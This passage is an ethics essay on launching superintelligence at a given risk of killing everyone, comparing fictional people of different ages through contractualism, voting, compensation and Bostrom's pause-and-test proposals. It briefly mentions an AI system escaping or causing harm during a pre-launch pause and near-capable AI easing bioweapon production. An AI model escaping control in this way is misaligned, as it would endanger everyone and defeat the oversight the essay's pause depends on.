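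For many moral questions, considering only the reasons anyone in a given position would have is a sensible way to ignore personal quirks. But being young or old is also a position. Anyone with 55 years left has a strong reason to reject a principle that allows a launch at a 60% risk, and anyone with nine years left has a strong reason to reject one that forbids it. To choose between these objections, we have to compare how serious they are, which depends on the differences the method was meant to remove.

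A rule that gives old patients priority for a vaccine disadvantages Ana at 25 but benefits her at 80, if she lives that long, so she could accept it as fair over her whole life. A launch doesn't balance out in this way because it happens only once. Ana won't reach 80 if it fails, and Carla won't get to be 25 again if nobody launches.

We could also describe the positions more broadly. If the only position is that of a mortal human being who might live longer, Ana and Carla share it, and there may be just one verdict. But that description leaves out their ages, just as a veil would. If we use narrower positions, such as being old, ill and without grandchildren, we may get as many verdicts as there are people.

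It is equally unclear whether being cautious is a position. If it isn't, Ben's twin has no generic reason that Ben lacks, so the twin's objection doesn't count. In *Contractualism and Risk Preferences*, Scharding (2020) argues that contractualists can't ignore such objections. She considers two contractualist accounts of when we may expose others to risk, and finds that neither accommodates people's different attitudes to risk. Whatever threshold of acceptable risk these accounts set, some people could reasonably reject it because their attitudes differ.

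Her remedy is to permit only risks below the population's average risk preference. This reflects people's actual attitudes, which generic reasons might leave out. But if we measure the preferences of Ben and his twin by their break-even risks, the average is again 58%, which permits a launch at 50% that the twin would refuse. If he could reasonably reject a threshold that ignored his caution, it isn't obvious why he must accept one that includes his caution in an average but still permits risks he would refuse. A limit on launching also doesn't settle how long others may make Carla wait.

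### Consent or fairness?

We can tell whether a justification depends on consent by asking what would happen if the person objected. If the unconscious man woke up and refused the transfusion, the doctor could no longer justify it by saying that he would consent. Ana's refusal doesn't undermine the veil argument in this way, because its supporters expected some people to object once they knew who they were. Her refusal doesn't settle the matter for Scanlon either, because he asks whether people could reasonably reject a principle, not whether they do.

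The Risk Principle is closer to consent, because the default stops applying once we know what a person would choose. Buchak leaves open whether the person's preference is enough or whether they must actually consent. But a government can't defer to both Ben and his twin. Once it weighs their attitudes to risk against each other, it is deciding what would be fair to them.

A fair rule for distributing risk could justify a launch or a delay even to someone who dislikes the result. But its defenders must give moral arguments for their choices, including how cautious to be and whether to count whole lifespans or only the years people have left. They can't answer Ana's or Carla's objections by saying that she has, in a sense, already agreed. And if Enoch is right that political authority is largely a matter of sovereignty, even a fair rule isn't enough if someone else decides to impose it.

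## Keeping the differences: vetoes, majorities, compensation and complaints

Another approach is to keep people's differences, work out what each person would accept, and look for a rule that combines their answers into one decision. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise leaves everyone with 100 years to live, and that Ana, Ben and Carla are risk-neutral. Launching gives each of them 50 expected years. Ana refuses because she would lose five expected years, while Ben and Carla accept because they would gain 20 and 41.

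### A veto for everyone

Under unanimity, the rule closest to consent, nobody may do to a person what she would refuse. This gives Ana a veto over the launch. But Carla would refuse just as firmly to go without superintelligence, so it also gives her a veto over not launching. Unanimity therefore forbids both options, even though one of them has to happen.

The usual solution is to treat one option as the default, which needs nobody's agreement. If the default is not to launch, everyone must agree to a launch, so the highest permitted risk is 45%, the limit of Ana, the most reluctant of the three. If the default is to launch, everyone must agree to stop it, so the limit is Carla's 91%. For any risk in between, the choice of default determines whether the launch goes ahead. With eight billion people, a default of not launching would amount to a ban, and a default of launching would permit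 almost any launch.

### Should "no launch" be the default?

The best argument for making "no launch" the default is that imposing a risk is worse than withholding a rescue. If a launch fails, the people responsible have killed Ana, who would probably have lived for decades. Without a launch, Carla dies of old age or disease, which nobody inflicted on her. Similarly, a chemist who gives up research to open a bakery doesn't wrong the patients her next drug would have saved.

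That comparison suits a developer who decides not to launch, but it fits a government that stops a willing developer less well. The government is more like someone who holds back a lifeguard than someone who declines to swim out. It also has to enforce its ban, and Bostrom worries that the powers needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. Carla can fairly say that a ban is something other people do to her.

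Ana's side can reply that we may hold back a lifeguard if his boat would run over other swimmers on the way. The danger to Ana might justify a ban in the same way, and a government could give that reason without pretending that Carla agrees.

Bostrom points out that life without superintelligence isn't safe. This refutes the claim that not launching protects everyone, but not the argument about imposing risks, which doesn't depend on Carla being safe. Similarly, surgeons may not take a heart from a healthy visitor, even though the patient who needs it isn't safe without it.

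The launch is less clear-cut than the transplant because Ana might benefit from it too. At a 46% risk, she would lose only one expected year by accepting, while Carla would lose 45 if Ana's refusal blocked the launch. It is hard to believe that such a small loss should always justify a veto.

"Default" can also mean whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. That may be a launch, since companies are competing to build more capable systems. But predicting that a company will launch a system doesn't give the company permission to launch it. Whichever default we choose, we need a moral argument for it, and we will be imposing it on either Ana or Carla without her agreement.

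### Counting votes

Ben and Carla outvote Ana, so under majority rule the launch goes ahead. But this result depends on the voters' ages. If everyone expected to live to 80, as Ana and Ben do, people over 30 would have fewer than 50 years left and would accept, while people under 30 would refuse. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so the vote would be close to a tie.

In a vote that close, the rules about who may vote can decide the result. Suppose half of all people are under 30 and three-tenths are under 18. If everyone counts, the vote is tied. If only adults count, five in seven accept, although the excluded children have the most years to lose. If parents may also vote on behalf of their children, a mother of 35 would vote yes for herself and no for her five-year-old.

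Small changes to the figures can also change how people vote. At a 55% risk, the dividing line would move from age 30 to 35. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. A 25-year-old who expects to die ten years earlier than Ana has 45 years left and would vote with Ben.

Majority rule also ignores how much each voter has at stake. In a group of two people like Ana and one like Carla, the majority would refuse the launch to save five expected years each, and Carla would lose 41. If Ana, Ben and Carla voted on a date instead, using the timing formula from earlier, Ben's date would win, and the middle voter would in effect become the representative person. Carla would vote with Ben against any later date, and Ana would vote with him against any earlier one.

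Even a clear majority wouldn't show that Ana consents. In a real election, she could try to persuade the others, and taking part might oblige her to accept a result she voted against. A hypothetical election gives her no chance to argue or vote. Anyone who predicts that Ben and Carla would vote yes uses the same calculation to predict that Ana would vote no, and so has to admit that she doesn't agree.

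If everyone's age is known, she can see that she would probably lose a majority vote, so she has little reason to agree to one unless she values its fairness for its own sake. She also can't hope to reverse the decision at the next election if the launch kills her. Carla is in a similar position if she loses the vote, because she may not live until then.

### What would win Ana over

Instead of outvoting Ana, the others could offer her a better deal. With the risk still at 50%, she needs at least 110 years from a successful launch to break even, twice the 55 years she already has. The figures below apply the formulas from earlier sections to her case.

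| If Ana… | She needs a successful launch to bring |
|---|---|
| is risk-neutral | 110 years |
| values later years less ($g=0.26$) | 140 years |
| values humanity's survival as much as 100 years of her own life | 210 years |
| gives extra weight to death ($r=p^2$) | 220 years |
| is as cautious as Buchak's limit allows | 330 years |
| discounts future years at 3% | no number is enough |

If, after a successful launch, the three could share out their 300 years, they could give a risk-neutral Ana the 110 years she needs, Ben his 60 and Carla her 18, with 112 left over. If Ana is as cautious as Buchak's limit allows, she alone needs 330 years, which is more than the total.

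People can't hand over years of life, but they could offer Ana money or a better life after the launch. If those 100 years were 10% better than her life now, a risk-neutral Ana would break even. At Buchak's limit, the years would have to be 3.3 times as good as her life now. She would also need to trust the people making the offer. If she thinks she has only an even chance of getting the promised treatment after a successful launch, and would otherwise have her usual 55 years, the treatment would have to give her 165 years.

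Economists sometimes use a weaker test, the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, the philosopher John Broome criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for relying on it to value lives by what people are willing to pay. He says economists' reasons for rejecting it are 70 years old, and that no one can truly avoid comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. The criterion would be an especially poor basis for consent, because Ana would hypothetically agree in return for a payment that nobody makes.

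### When compensation comes too late

Every figure in the table is for something Ana would receive after a successful launch. If it fails, she can't receive anything, and nobody is left to pay her.

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains why it matters whether compensation goes to the victims or to everyone at risk. Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets nothing out of air travel, loses an arm when part of an aeroplane falls on him. He is one of ten million people living under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The airlines could pay that to each victim, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and give the victims nothing more. Both schemes are worth the same to a risk-neutral person beforehand, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents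 had settled the matter.

People can be compensated for a failed launch only by being paid in advance. Paying only in advance wouldn't be callous in quite the same way, because Jeb's complaint is that others could easily do more for him, and nobody could do anything for Ana after a failed launch. But the kind of compensation Endörfer thinks victims are owed would be unavailable, since he counts death among the harms that no payment can make up for.

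An advance payment could still improve the time Ana has before the launch. Suppose the launch is a year away and a success would give her 100 years counted from today. The payment would have to make the year before the launch worth five and a half ordinary years to her. With five years' notice, each year would need to be only one and a half times as good as usual. With ten years' notice, she would need no payment, because the wait would give her enough life already, assuming she survives the wait and the risk stays at 50%.

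Money may also be worth less to Ana here than it would be in most dangerous jobs. A miner's children can inherit his wages if he dies at work, but a failed launch would kill her family too.

Compensating Carla for a ban would be easier in one way, because she would be alive to receive the payment. But each of her nine years would have to be more than five times as good as it is now to make up for losing the chance of a launch.

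### People who have no price

Most of us accept small risks of death for modest benefits. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time* describes how an analyst might use this to calculate the cost of a project such as a long tunnel. If a million people would each accept $100 for an extra one-in-100,000 risk of dying, the project would be expected to cause about ten deaths at a total cost of $100 million, or $10 million per life. But if the ten people who would die were identified in advance, they might refuse any sum. Broome's *Trying to value a life* (1978) calls it illegitimate to replace a death with many small risks of death in this way.

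There is no such list for a launch that either kills everyone or kills nobody. The example still shows why we can't find Ana's price by scaling up what she accepts for small risks. If she accepts $100 for a one-in-100,000 risk, scaling up gives $5 million for a 50% risk. She might refuse that and every larger sum, because there may be a limit to how much money can improve her life, as there was in Jones's model when $\gamma$ was 2 or 3. Some people may also refuse on principle, as Enoch's Christian Scientist would refuse a transfusion however much she was paid.

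Finding the right price wouldn't establish consent either. In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm argues that even if we know what a person prefers, we can't treat that as her consent. She is replying to the argument that someone who is indifferent between no harm and a harm with compensation doesn't mind the harm, so it is permissible. A voter who has read only one candidate's policies may prefer him for the moment, but nobody else may cast her vote for him on that basis, because it is up to her to decide when she knows enough to choose.

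Hayenhjelm also worries that people could exploit the poor by harming them and then making them better off overall. In the AI case, someone with little to lose might accept a small payment for a large risk. If developers could impose the risk on anyone whose price they had met, it would cost them least to impose it on the poorest people.

She still sees a use for compensation, because a good offer can persuade people to agree to a risk they would otherwise refuse. It can also make the burdens of a risk fairer, for example when everyone has agreed to nuclear power but some people live next to the plant. In either case, someone has to make Ana the offer and let her answer. Promising her 110 years and assuming she accepts would be another appeal to hypothetical consent.

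### Ana's complaint and Carla's

If Ana won't agree, the group could still ask whose objection is stronger. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses theories that compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding up everyone's gains and losses. A worker suffering painful electric shocks has a stronger complaint than any one football fan who would miss part of a match during the rescue, so we should rescue him however many fans are watching.

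For the choice between launching at a 50% risk and never launching, the complaints compare as follows.

| | Ana, if someone launches | Carla, if nobody launches |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible loss | 55 years, if the launch fails | 91 years, if it would have succeeded |
| Chance of that loss | 50% | 50% |
| Overall loss in expected years | 5 | 41 |
| Age at death if it happens | 25 | 89 |

Carla's complaint is much larger in expected years, but Ana would end up with a far shorter life. *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off* describes a "Competing Claims View" on which a person's claim is stronger the more she can expect to gain and the worse off she is compared with others. Ana's claim gets extra weight if dying at 25 makes her worse off, but each of her expected years would have to count more than eight times as much as one of Carla's to reverse the result. Someone who thinks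 killing is much worse than failing to save might give Ana's complaint that much weight. On Cibinel's account, attitudes to risk can also affect how strong a complaint is.

It isn't obvious that we should discount people's complaints by how unlikely they are to be harmed. Steuwer uses a case from Michael Otsuka in which a government must either cause Bob Johnson to lose a leg or release a cloud of dust over California. The dust would kill the one person among forty million who has a rare genetic condition, and nobody knows who that is. Each Californian's risk is tiny, but one particular person is already certain to die if the government releases the dust, and Steuwer thinks her complaint should count in full. If a truly random wheel selected the victim instead, he would discount everyone's complaint to match their tiny risk.

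A delay resembles the dust in that some people already have an illness that will kill them within two years, though nobody knows who all of them are. If Steuwer is right, we shouldn't reduce such a person's complaint against a two-year delay just because most people will survive it. She would lose a 50% chance of 100 years, or close to 50 expected years. If two years of safety work would lower the risk from 50% to 40%, Ana's complaint against launching now is only about 11 expected years. Even if the delay removed the risk, Ana's complaint would be about 50 years, so the two complaints would be roughly equal.

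If the person with the largest complaint always gets their way, a dying person could block almost any delay when the risk is 50% or less. Somebody is always about to die, so this rule would give the dying too much power.

Endörfer describes a tie-breaker that could limit it. When the harms on both sides are comparable, we can choose the option that harms fewer people. For example, we let ambulances ignore some traffic rules even though one of them may kill a pedestrian, because more people would die if they all drove slowly. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay, and launching now would have at most an even chance of saving them. If the delay cut the risk from 50% to 40%, it would prevent 800 million expected deaths. The tie-breaker therefore favours waiting, though Endörfer notes that not all contractualists accept such arguments.

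His own version of contractualism has an odd result when applied to the launch. It usually forbids a practice if someone is almost certain to die from it and nobody faces a comparable harm without it. A launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone doesn't meet the first condition, but air travel does if falling debris is bound to kill someone eventually. Steuwer objects to treating near-certain harm as a separate category. Suppose a coin toss will harm one of two people whichever side comes up, but nobody if the coin lands on its edge. Harm is then no longer guaranteed, but that shouldn't make any moral difference. So the chance that a launch harms nobody isn't a good reason to dismiss Ana's complaint.

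The strength of a complaint also depends on whether there is another way to address it. Endörfer quotes Yunmeng Cai's principle that people can reasonably reject a risky practice when a similar benefit is available at a lower risk. If a safer treatment could give Carla most of what she wants, Ana can point to it in answer to Carla's complaint, and has a much stronger case against launching than she would if only superintelligence could save Carla.

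### A cure without a launch

The rules so far all apply to a fixed choice between launching and not launching. Changing the options may do more to help Ana and Carla agree. Bostrom says that a breakthrough against ageing could come from ordinary research, less advanced AI, or specialised uses of an advanced system that stop short of full deployment.

If rejuvenation left all three with 60 years to live, each would break even at a 40% risk, so they would all refuse the 50% gamble. But more modest medicine could widen the differences between them. If new drugs added 15 years to Ana's life, 10 to Ben's and 5 to Carla's, they would break even at risks of 30%, 60% and 86%, and the gap between Ana and Carla would grow from 46 percentage points to 56.

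Treatments that stop ageing without reversing it would have an even stronger effect of this kind. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. He suggests that people might then prefer to launch in 50 years, because waiting that long would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. That may be true of people who are young today. But if Carla stopped ageing, she would keep the 4.1% yearly death rate of an 80-year-old woman and have about a 12% chance of surviving 50 years. Ana would keep the death rate of a 25-year-old and have about a 97% chance. She could also expect to live for well over a thousand years without AI, so she would refuse any risk for a prize of 100 years.

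Faster research on ageing therefore narrows the disagreement only if it produces treatments in time to help people who are already old. Bostrom doubts that medicine will cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach the whole world. He also thinks AI systems just short of full capability are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them, for example by making bioweapons easier to produce. An AI able to cure ageing may also be dangerous itself, in which case medical AI would not be a real alternative to the launch. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough without superintelligence could make it best to launch considerably later, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

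If everyone could live for centuries without superintelligence, nobody would have to hurry to launch it to save Carla, and its main benefit would be a better life. Bostrom thinks it could still make sense to launch eventually, provided that life afterwards would be much better and safety work continued to lower the risk.

### A short pause at the end

Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards the capability to build superintelligence and then being ready to pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it directly and use it to help with their work. In his model, the fastest progress lasts for weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly rapid progress and then a long slowdown.

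Suppose a six-month pause would cut the risk from 50% to 25%. Launching after the pause would be worth about 75 expected years to Ana, so she would now accept it. Carla has only about a 2% chance of dying in those six months, so she would benefit from the pause even if the risk fell only to 49%. All three would prefer launching after the pause to launching immediately or never.

This is also something of a bargain between Ana and Carla. Carla gets faster progress up to that point, and Ana gets extra caution at the end. It is a bad bargain for Ana if hurrying means skipping safety work that nobody can make up for later, or if the system can escape or cause other harm during the pause.

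Testing could help too. Suppose the system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% risk of killing everyone, and its chance of failing a test equals that risk. Bostrom uses a similar test in his model. If the system passes, the estimated risk falls from 50% to 18%, and all three accept the launch. If it fails, the estimate rises to 82%, and only Carla still accepts. All three would rather launch only after a pass than never launch. Launching only after a pass would give Carla about 45 expected years, compared with 9 if the system is never launched and 50 if it is launched regardless of the result. Testing helps only if developers are willing to act on a failed test, which may be hard if a competitor is close behind.

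How long a pause can last depends partly on who starts it. Bostrom thinks the leading developer could safely pause for as long as its lead over competitors lasts, which he puts at only a few months. Such a short pause limits the danger that Carla faces an endless delay, but it may leave too little time to make the launch acceptable to Ana. A government or an international agreement could allow more time, though work might move to less careful developers or secret projects, which could raise the risk for everyone.

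A longer pause could also become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to someone who means to go swimming but keeps putting off getting into the cold water. He mentions that the United States and China might limit this danger by suspending large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their main AI centres are idle. A fixed end date would give Carla some protection against an indefinite delay, but Ana would still need a reason to believe that the risk will be low enough by then.
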